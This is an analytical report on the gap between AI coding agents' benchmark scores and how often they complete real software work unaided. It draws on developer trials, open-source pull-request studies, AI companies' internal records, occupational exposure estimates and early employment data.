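AI agents complete real work unaided less often than they pass benchmarks. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97%. The two figures measure different things, though, and workplace results are in some ways harder to interpret because people choose which work to give an agent and step in when it goes wrong.

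### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known experiment on AI at work is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, when the tools were much weaker than today's. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

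Tasks took 19% longer on average with AI. Before they began, the developers had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

In April 2025, the best model passed the tests on about 64% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, yet AI did not save these developers any time. Both results can be true because the trial measured how fast people worked with AI's help, while the benchmark measures how much AI can finish alone. Suppose an agent completes half of a developer's one-hour tasks, but checking each attempt takes 35 minutes. If the developer redoes the failed tasks from scratch, the average task takes 35 + 0.5 × 60 = 65 minutes, five minutes longer than without the agent. The developers also knew their code very well, so they had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would.

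In February 2026, METR reported data from a follow-up study with newer AI tools. Developers who had also been in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less. The margin of error for each estimate included zero. METR thought the estimates probably understated the true time savings because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

Some developers declined to join the study because they would have had to do part of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had left some tasks out for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who was willing to take part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

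Developers can change the result a great deal by holding back tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI reduces five of them to 20 minutes each and makes no difference to the rest, so the whole set takes 33% less time. If the developer submits only two of the five tasks that AI speeds up, along with the other five, the measured saving falls to 19%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the withheld tasks were never in the experiment.

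### Agent use and output at a company

Many engineers now give agents whole tasks. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, over five weeks in summer 2026. For each week, it compared the number of tokens an engineer's agents used with the number of commits (saved changes to the code) the engineer made.

Engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens. When the weeks were sorted into five groups by number of commits, a heavy week in each group (the 90th percentile of token use) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as a light one (the 10th percentile).

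The relationship could be weak even if the agents achieved a lot. Engineers chose when to use them and may have relied on them most in weeks with the hardest problems. Commits also omit design, review and research. When the company surveyed employees about the agents they had used that week, 89% of the evaluations by technical staff covered an agent they had used for something other than writing code. Agents are therefore doing work that no pull-request benchmark covers, but token counts don't measure how useful that work is.

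Agarwal and colleagues cite two studies that found larger increases in output. In one, a company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. The number rose 2.09-fold, but spending on AI rose at least twentyfold. Engineers with this target can also reach it by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. In the other, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used GitHub Copilot most than in weeks without it. All these results are for engineers working with AI, so they provide little evidence of what agents could complete on their own.

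### Agents' pull requests in live projects

Open-source projects offer a closer comparison with the benchmarks because they decide whether to merge agents' real pull requests. Several studies use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. The data come from 2025 or earlier, so the agents studied are now well out of date.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compares pull requests from bot accounts, which it calls AI-only, with those that a person submitted with an agent's help. Both groups come from the same projects over the same period. The percentages and averages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

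| Who submitted the pull request | Number closed | Share merged | Merged ones with no comment or review from another person | Reviews per merged pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bot account (AI-only) | 8,596 | 55% | 2% | 3.2 |
| A person using an agent | 23,765 | 81% | 79% | 0.3 |
| A person, with no sign of an agent | 169,250 | 83% | 20% | 5.3 |

Projects merged a much smaller share of AI-only pull requests than of people's. Someone commented on or reviewed nearly all of the AI-only pull requests that were merged, but some of that feedback may have been simple approval, so we cannot tell how often the agents needed help.

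People who used an agent had almost the same merge rate as people who did not, but far fewer reviews. The contrast was greatest among contributors with no earlier code in the project, whose merged pull requests took an average of about four hours to close with an agent and 3.7 days without one. Gao and colleagues suggest that people mostly gave agents easy tasks. Some contributors may also have merged their own changes, and an unreviewed merge is much weaker evidence of quality than a maintainer's approval.

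The division between AI-only and assisted pull requests is also imprecise. Devin submits work from its own bot account, while researchers recognise Codex's work by a label in the name of the branch (the separate copy of the code on which a contributor works). A patch that Codex wrote and a person submitted unchanged would still count as assisted.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, counted 9,428 pull requests by agents in 489 popular Python projects up to November 2025. The projects merged 77% of them, but the rate varied widely between agents:

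| Agent | Closed pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of the pull requests, and without it the overall rate would be about 55%. The table is not a ranking of the agents' abilities, partly because they worked in different projects. Also, if one product lets users inspect a change before submitting it and another opens a pull request as soon as it starts work, the second will have more rejections even if its code is equally good.

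Merge rates also varied by type of task. People used agents mostly for repetitive, well-structured work, and narrow, clearly defined tasks generally had higher and steadier merge rates than tasks requiring a broad understanding of the project. This fits the results of controlled tests, in which agents did much worse when the task was less clearly defined. The difference in merge rates was smaller in the last quarter of each project's period of agent use.

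Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the people's, or less likely. But maintainers had already rejected many of the agents' worst changes, and agents may have had easier tasks, so the result doesn't show that agents would do as well as people on everything.

### How people choose what to delegate

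Few projects have written rules on what to give an agent, so the choice mostly falls to individual contributors. Gao and colleagues examined the documents of 145 projects and found guidance on AI agents in only 19. Most of it covered practical matters such as disclosing the use of AI, though one project said that a person should write certain files.

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) compares the use of agents by core developers, who do most of a project's work, and peripheral developers, who contribute less. It covers 9,427 closed pull requests by agents up to August 2025. Peripheral developers used agents evenly for bug fixes, new features, documentation and tests, while core developers used them more for documentation and tests. The developers who knew the code best therefore gave agents less bug fixing, which dominates SWE-bench, possibly because they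 could fix a bug themselves faster than they could check an agent's fix.

The projects merged 72% of these pull requests, and developers accepted an average of 74.1% without modifying the code. If the second figure applies to the merged pull requests, about 54% of all closed pull requests were merged as the agent wrote them. This is the closest figure in these studies to a rate of autonomous completion, but it has errors in both directions. The agent may have had help from a reviewer who told it what to correct, and peripheral developers were more likely to merge an agent's work without running automated checks.

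However, some of the unmerged pull requests were never serious attempts. In one case, a developer asked Copilot to draft an experimental reorganisation of some code, then cancelled the job after looking at the first output. Cynthia and colleagues excluded unmerged pull requests from their analysis of what people use agents for, partly because of experiments like this.

Projects accepted a far larger share of this work than the maintainers in METR's study did. Those maintainers approved about 23% of AI-written patches for benchmark tasks, or about a third after METR's adjustment. The models came from roughly the same period, but METR's agents had one attempt at tasks somebody else had chosen, while people in live projects could pick suitable tasks, discard bad attempts and ask for corrections. Looser review probably also explains some of the difference.

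### OpenAI's records

OpenAI's September 2026 post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, describes how people in its research organisation use coding agents. The company grouped the agents' tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents had human help with many of their successes. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded on 60% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% unaided.

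OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share. That share somewhat understates planning, because a plan is usually much shorter than a program. Even so, OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

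Researchers asked their colleagues for technical help less often. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels for these requests, and OpenAI knew of no other channel run by people where the requests had gone instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting reported lower attendance. Fortune (2026) wrote that several teams had stopped holding these sessions, but OpenAI reported that only one had. This is some evidence that agents can make part of an engineer's coordination work unnecessary. The number of posts doesn't measure whether researchers got better answers from agents than from colleagues.

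OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents completed tasks with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

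The rates also varied by activity. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agents were good only at writing code. Monitoring may be easier because a failing run often produces clear warning signs, whereas code that serves models has to be fast and reliable across many computers. A high score for fixing bugs in Python libraries does not guarantee success even at other kinds of programming.

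These rates are also much lower than we would expect from METR's time horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which is about a working week. If we fit METR's curve to OpenAI's two October rates, using the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges (2.8 and 5.7 hours), it reaches 50% at a little over two hours. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's researchers used a mixture of models, and any intervention counted against the agent even if the agent would have recovered alone. But METR's tasks have clearer goals than most research, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

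OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The choice was hypothetical, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. The people OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgment. They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor.

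### Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI companies report a broader measure, the share of their research and development that AI performs. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of this work at the company in August, up from less than 1% in February.

According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. That is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation, one below the top. In Anthropic's example, Claude finds and repairs the fault in a broken data pipeline, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude has done nearly all the work, but the engineer still has to understand enough to decide.

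In one respect, the 26% is closer to a share of the job than a pass rate is, because Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent. However, the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and people still need to correct some of the work Claude leads, so the share it could complete unaided is probably lower.

Claude also writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That figure is easily mistaken for a share of the engineers' job, but it does not count the time people spend giving instructions and checking results. Anthropic reports that human code review has become the main constraint as Claude produces more code, and describes this as an example of Amdahl's law. The law comes from computer design, and says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate.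 If coding takes a share *c* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*k*)

In Meyer and colleagues' survey, coding and bug fixing take up 31% of developers' working time. If AI makes that work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, developers get through their work 1.39 times as fast. Even if coding and bug fixing took no time, they would work only 1.45 times as fast.

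In a post on LessWrong, Kwa applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's growing code output, though others at METR disagreed with the model. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase useful code only up to a limit. If code output grew beyond that limit, the other work had also become faster, people had moved their time to coding, or more of the code was going to waste. Code counts alone cannot show which of these happened.

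In a May 2026 external review of Anthropic's evidence, METR gave little weight to the company's survey of how its staff used AI. The sample was small, and METR also cited the wording of the questions and its own findings that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. METR used more evidence in its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance was probably the main reason.

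That estimate concerns the company's results, so it is better evidence of useful work than a count of tokens or lines of code. But it did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Like METR's trials, the assessment measures how much faster people work with AI. That speedup could increase a great deal even if agents seldom finished anything alone.

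### Why these rates differ from pass rates

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks, but a rate measured at work depends on which tasks people delegate. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have given agents different tasks in October than in March, so better agents may not explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%.

The company's own figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose researchers delegated only two activities, monitoring training runs, with a success rate of 79%, and writing code that serves models, with a rate of 25%. If monitoring made up 20% of the tasks, the overall rate would be

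0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% = 36%

If monitoring made up 60% of the tasks, the rate would be 57%, even though the agents had not improved at either activity. The success rate could also stay the same or fall while the agents get better, because people may give agents harder work as they come to trust them.

The completion rate covers only the tasks that people delegate to agents. If researchers delegated 60% of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents completed 46% of those, agents would have completed about 28% of all such tasks. Agents might also have completed some of the other 40% if researchers had delegated them.

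The grading is less certain than on a benchmark, whose tests at least treat every patch the same way. OpenAI used an AI classifier, and AI judges can miss many failures, as most did on *CoworkerBench* when they had no list of checks. In its September analysis, OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the classifier found 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 uncertain outcomes among 100 tasks, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. OpenAI changed its method before November, so the figures in its two posts are not directly comparable.

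Human intervention makes the comparison even harder. A researcher might step in because an agent was about to fail, or because they had changed their mind about what they wanted. Only the first reason shows a limit of the agent, since researchers would change their minds with a human assistant too. Benchmark agents work from a fixed description, so the request never changes partway through a task.

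Researchers at AI companies are also unusual users. They can try models before anyone else and have colleagues who build the agents. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which few employers would pay for each engineer. Their success rates may be higher than those of ordinary software teams for these reasons, but AI research may also involve more unsolved problems, which could make their success rates lower. OpenAI's figures cover infrastructure builders and managers as well as scientists, but do not show how the results would differ for a team that maintains, say, a payroll system.

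*Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that capability benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice, and proposes tracking measures such as how researchers divide their time. Such records would help, but they would still depend on which tasks people choose to give to AI. A company could avoid this by choosing tasks at random from its engineers' ordinary work, letting an agent attempt each one without help, and having a maintainer judge the results. Engineers could still use AI for everything else, so they would have less reason to hold back tasks than the developers in METR's follow-up had.

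## What exposure estimates say about software jobs

Economists estimate how much AI could affect an occupation by rating each of its tasks and combining the ratings into an exposure score. Software jobs rank near the top on most of these scores. But the best-known scores count a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes, which is a much weaker condition than AI finishing the task unaided.

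### How a task gets its score

Many later estimates build on the work of Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O\*NET's task lists, and had human annotators and GPT-4 separately label the work on them:

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| E0 | AI saves little or no time, or makes the result worse |
| E1 | A language model alone could cut the time by at least half at equal quality |
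| E2 | The model alone could not do this, but software built on top of it could |

Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, the three occupation scores are

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Eloundou and colleagues treat α as a lower bound on exposure and ζ as an upper bound. The half weight in β allows for the cost of building the additional software. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, three of them E1, five E2 and two E0, would have an α of 30%, a β of 55% and a ζ of 80%. Coding agents are the kind of additional software that E2 covers, so ζ has become the more relevant score for programming.

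The paper's table of the most exposed occupations lists five for each score, and does not include software developers or computer programmers. The closest entries are blockchain engineers, with an α of 94% and a β of 97% on GPT-4's labels, and web and digital interface designers, with a ζ of 100% on the human labels. Anthropic later averaged β across all computing and mathematical occupations, weighted by employment, and got 94%. Software developers are one of the largest occupations in that group, so their score is probably high.

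Eloundou and colleagues also compared exposure with the skills each occupation needs. Software engineers need both programming, which had the strongest link to high α and β scores of the 11 skills examined, and critical thinking, which was linked to lower exposure.

### Why a score near 1 does not mean autonomous completion

Suppose AI exactly halved the time for every task in a job. All three scores could be 100%, even though a person would still be working on every task and AI could do none of the job unaided. A job that AI could do entirely by itself would also score 100%. A task that AI made 40% faster, however, would count as unexposed.

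Eloundou and colleagues warn that a high exposure score does not necessarily mean AI can fully automate the tasks. But they also report that when they checked their own labels, a 50% time saving corresponded closely to whether the software could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. Exposure may therefore often involve more than light assistance, though this correspondence was the researchers' impression and they did not test it by having AI do the work.

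The labels themselves are uncertain. The annotators knew language models well but mostly did not do the jobs they were judging. They and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks about whether a model alone could halve the time, which sounds reassuring until we allow for chance. The humans marked 15% of tasks as directly exposed and GPT-4 marked 14%. If each had handed out its labels at random, they would still have agreed on

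0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86 = 75%

of tasks, mostly because both said no. Agreement was better once the raters could also count added software. Among the cases that divided them were meetings and negotiations, where AI could in theory help but several people would have to change their habits first. The same kind of work divides people over what pull-request benchmarks leave out.

The labels also date from 2023, when the reference models were from the GPT-3.5 family, and the scores count tasks, not hours.

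### What people already give to AI

In March 2026, Anthropic proposed a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person and Claude work together gets half. Anthropic then averages the results across each occupation's tasks, weighting each task by the time it takes.

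Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Computing and mathematical occupations as a whole averaged 33%, far below the 94% for β. Programmers raise the observed average, so the other occupations in the group must average less than 33%.

Anthropic labels the 94% as the share of tasks that AI "could theoretically perform", but the annotators judged only whether AI could halve the time a task takes. The 75% is just as easy to misread, because a task counts as covered once it has enough traffic, even if most programmers still do it themselves and Claude often fails at it. Anthropic's data also come from a product popular with programmers. In February 2026 coding was still its most common use, at 35%, according to The Decoder.

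In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) looked for stronger evidence that people had handed work over to AI. They collected about 888,000 skill files from GitHub, which contain instructions for an agent to do a recurring piece of work. They then used a language program to measure how closely each file's description resembled each O\*NET task. Computer programmers ranked first of 748 occupations, software testers second and software developers joint fourth.

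In this ranking, programmers score 0.191 and developers score 0.175. These scores are averages of textual similarity, so they do not mean that agents do 19% or 18% of the work. People who publish files on GitHub are also disproportionately programmers. The closeness of the two scores is more informative, because it shows that the agent instructions people have written resemble developers' broader list of tasks almost as closely as programmers' narrower one. This resemblance does not guarantee that agents do the tasks well.

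### Whether the results are good enough

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, MIT researchers Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of 41 models' answers to examples of over 6,000 O\*NET tasks. The evaluators had experience of the kind of work they judged, and they scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without edits.

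In computing and mathematical occupations, 55.6% of answers reached that level, compared with 60% overall. Software work therefore looks slightly harder for AI than average on this measure, although it ranks near the top for exposure. Both can be true because the study included only tasks on which AI seemed likely to cut the time needed by at least 10%. It therefore compares the text-based parts of a programmer's job with the text-based parts of other jobs, such as a nurse's or a mechanic's.

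Producing an answer that is usable without edits is much closer to completing a task autonomously than halving the time it takes. But each example came with all the information needed to do it, as in a pull-request benchmark, and none required opening files, using other software or talking to colleagues over several exchanges. The figure is also an average over models of very different sizes and ages, the newest of them from 2025, so current models would do better.

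Mertens and colleagues found that models' success rates fall less steeply as tasks get longer than METR's data suggest. In computing and mathematics, their results imply that making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate from 56% to about 48%. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the slope was about four times as steep, which would lower the rate from 56% to about 30%. They suggest that METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have more definite right answers than ordinary work. Another possible explanation is that people reading a long answer miss faults that a test would catch. As they gathered more data, their estimate of how long it takes for the length of task models can manage to double fell from 3.8 months in the first version in March to 2.7 months in the July revision.

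*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, surveyed 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts about how much human involvement 844 tasks need and how much workers want. Its scale runs from H1, where an agent handles the task alone, to H5, where the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The experts placed most of computer programmers' tasks at H1 and most of IT project managers' tasks at H4, where the agent needs human input to succeed. This is the clearest sign in any of these measures that software jobs divide into work AI can do alone and work it can't. But the experts, who built or studied agents, did not test them on the tasks. They gave their ratings in the first half of 2025, and METR's maintainers later rejected most of the patches written by models from around that time.

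Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, mostly to free time for more valuable work. For nearly half of all tasks, though, they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. A company could therefore keep people involved in work that an agent could finish, which would lower any exposure estimate based on use.

### How much an agent could take over

The newest index, from *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), was designed for agents. Two Claude models rated all 18,796 O\*NET tasks on a four-level scale: no meaningful role for an agent, step-by-step assistance, partial delegation and full delegation. Full delegation means a person only assigns the task and accepts the result, which is nearly the same as autonomous completion.

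In the models' ratings, agents could do substantial parts of 47.6% of the tasks but all of only 2.4%. A task with even one step that needs a person is rated only partly delegable, so long tasks are seldom rated fully delegable. Tasks that take a person about 12 minutes were the most likely to be rated fully delegable.

Database designers and administrators are the closest occupation to software development among the published results. All of their tasks are rated at least partly delegable, but fully delegable tasks make up only 6.4% of the total when weighted by importance and frequency, so the occupation's score depends heavily on whether partly delegable tasks count. The models estimated that agents could take over 64.6% of the working time.

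The low figures for full delegation depend heavily on who does the rating. People who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers judged 50 of them, or 17%, fully delegable. The models rated 42 of those 50 as partly delegable, usually on the grounds that somebody should check the result. The ratings also depend on wording. Telling the main rating model that it was a coding agent raised the share of tasks it rated at least partly delegable from 38% to 57%.

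| Source | What counts | Result for software work |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, averaged by Anthropic | AI could halve the time (β) | 94% for computing and mathematics |
| Anthropic | People already use Claude for the task | 75% for programmers, 33% for computing and mathematics |
| Lee and colleagues | Published agent instructions resemble the task | Programmers 1st and developers joint 4th of 748 |
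| Mertens and colleagues | The output needs no edits | 55.6% for computing and mathematics |
| Shao and colleagues | Experts think AI could do the task alone | Most programmers' tasks, few project managers' tasks |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | An agent could do part, or all, of the task | 100% in part and 6.4% in full for database designers |

The measures largely agree on which occupations AI affects most. Scores for partial delegation correlate at 0.93 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, and programmers score higher than other software workers in the measures that separate them. Some of this agreement comes from shared data, because every measure uses O\*NET's tasks and Anthropic's also uses the 2023 labels.

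Exposure estimates differ on how much software work is exposed, mainly because they count different things. Stricter conditions tend to give lower figures. None of the estimates provides an autonomous completion rate for software developers' tasks, which a benchmark pass rate would need to be checked against. Such a rate would be hard to define anyway because O\*NET's task descriptions are broad.

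### From faster tasks to a faster job

Even perfect task scores would not show what happens to the job. Amdahl's law is a simple starting point, and Anthropic used it to explain why code review had become its main constraint.

If AI makes a share *s* of the job *k* times faster, that share takes *s*/*k* of the original working time, and the rest still takes 1 − *s*. Dividing the old time by the new gives a speed-up of

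1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

A share of 0.2 is close to survey figures for the time spent on coding in the narrow sense, while 0.6 is nearer to the estimate for database designers.

| How much faster the accelerated work becomes | Whole job when *s* = 0.2 | Whole job when *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.11 times | 1.43 times |
| 10 times | 1.22 times | 2.17 times |
| It takes no time at all | 1.25 times | 2.50 times |

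Doubling the speed of 60% of the job saves more time than eliminating 20% of it. An agent that is moderately useful for specifications, reviews, debugging and coding could therefore be worth more to an employer than one that writes perfect patches but does nothing else.

The same formula shows how little a high exposure score guarantees. If 94% of a job's time were exposed and AI only halved that time, the minimum needed to count as exposed, the job would become 1.89 times as fast. That would be a very large change, but people would still work 53% of the original hours.

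Checking AI output can use up much of the gain. If AI makes 60% of the job ten times faster, but people then spend a fifth of their old working week checking the output, the job takes 0.4 + 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.66 of the original time. The speed-up is then 1.52 times, down from 2.17 times without checking.

None of this determines how many people a company employs. At a speed-up of 2.17, a team of ten could produce its old output with between four and five people, or more than double its output with all ten. The choice depends on how much more software customers would buy if it were cheaper.

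### Whether one weak step spoils the product

Amdahl's law treats slow steps as a matter of time. Economists also use a model in which a weak step ruins the value of everything else. They call it the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If each step has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, the value of the product is

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a software feature goes through requirements, design, coding, review and release, and its value is the product of the quality scores of those steps. If coding scores 0.5 and every other step scores 0.9, the value is 0.33. If an agent raises coding to a perfect 1, the value doubles to 0.66, but the value cannot rise further until people improve the other steps.

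Better coding also makes improvements in the other steps more valuable. Raising the quality of the requirements from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.036 to the product's value when coding quality is 0.5, and 0.073 when it is 1. An employer with excellent coding agents would have more reason to pay for someone good at working out requirements. According to Anthropic's summary of a 2025 paper by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, employment effects in jobs of this kind might appear only once AI has reached every task to some degree.

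The O-ring model fits some software faults better than others. The flaw in the Kubernetes scheduling proposal would have made even correct code useless, but Django was still useful while it accepted usernames that ended in a newline. Programmers can often repair a mistake after release, and reviews and tests exist to stop one person's error from spoiling the product. Multiplying the qualities leaves out these corrections, so the O-ring argument is stronger for a payment system than for an internal web page.

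The steps themselves may also change. Mertens and colleagues expect that companies will often reorganise jobs so that AI does the tasks it is good at and people keep those where they have an advantage. A software company might break features into small pieces that agents can test for themselves, or choose designs that agents find easy to change. That would increase *s*, the share of the work that AI can accelerate, even if the models did not improve. The hope that coordination will shrink is one version of this argument.

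Reorganisation can protect jobs as well as remove them. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the author tried to get agents to do three parts of his own work and concluded that automating them would move the bottleneck elsewhere. For example, if AI wrote better questions for the organisation's podcast, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He argues that forecasts are too early when they reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will master it. Reading a coding benchmark as a forecast for software engineers is a clear example. He still expects AI to take over his job eventually.

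The effect on engineers who keep their jobs depends on which tasks AI automates. Mertens and colleagues cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that automation can raise or lower wages according to the expertise the automated tasks required. If agents take over simple fixes, the remaining work would require more experience, which could raise senior engineers' pay but leave beginners with less work to learn on. If agents instead take over the difficult programming, more people could do the remaining work, and pay might fall.

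### Employment so far

Earlier warnings based on task characteristics are a reason to treat exposure estimates with caution. Anthropic cites a well-known attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. Over the next ten years, employment in most of those jobs grew at a healthy rate.

In its March 2026 report, Anthropic compared unemployment rates for the quarter of US workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. It found no systematic increase in unemployment for the exposed group since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The method would detect a difference of about one percentage point.

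That result provides little information about software engineers in particular. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so a quarter of it is about 42.5 million, and one percentage point of that quarter is about 425,000. If nothing else changed in the exposed group, all 121,200 computer programmers could lose their jobs without causing a rise that large, and so could more than a fifth of programmers and software developers combined.

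Hiring shows some signs of change. Anthropic found that people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in the most exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the result was only just statistically significant. It found no such fall among older workers. It also cites a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. But researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that the overall mix of occupations had changed no more than usual.

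We would expect this pattern if agents were replacing the work that companies give to beginners. METR's finding that agents resembled capable newcomers more than experienced maintainers also supports this explanation. But the studies cover all exposed occupations, including customer service, and Anthropic's data end before the large improvement in agents during 2026.

Computer programming is the occupation closest to what pull-request benchmarks test. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of computer programmers to fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034, as TechInformed reports, which would mean roughly 7,000 fewer programmers. Software development is a much larger occupation, and the Bureau expects the group that includes software developers and testers to grow by about 15% over the same period. If developers grow at the same rate as their group, there would be about 250,000 more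 of them.

Anthropic found that, across all occupations, each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure went with 0.6 points less projected growth. For programmers, with 75% exposure, that amounts to only 4.5 points over ten years. The 2023 β scores had no such relationship with the projections. The projections are weak evidence. Anthropic notes that past projections were usually right about the direction of change but added little to what extending earlier trends would have shown.

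### Why AI's effect is hard to isolate

Researchers usually look for AI's effect by comparing exposed occupations with unexposed ones, assuming that both would have changed in similar ways without AI. But before ChatGPT's release, workers in the group Anthropic classed as most exposed earned 47% more than those in the unexposed group and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. A change in interest rates or trade policy could easily affect the two groups differently.

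The problem is worse in software because almost everyone in the industry is exposed to AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. In a comparison between programmers and cooks, that whole downturn would look like an effect of AI.

As recruitment of young people falls, those who are not hired may stay in an existing job, choose another occupation or go back to university. The official survey would not count many of them as unemployed programmers, because it records an unemployed person's last occupation and new graduates may not have had one.

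Comparing developers at companies that adopted agents early with those at companies that adopted them late would remove the effects of shocks common to the whole industry. But growing companies may buy new tools sooner, and AI would then appear to have created jobs they were going to add anyway.
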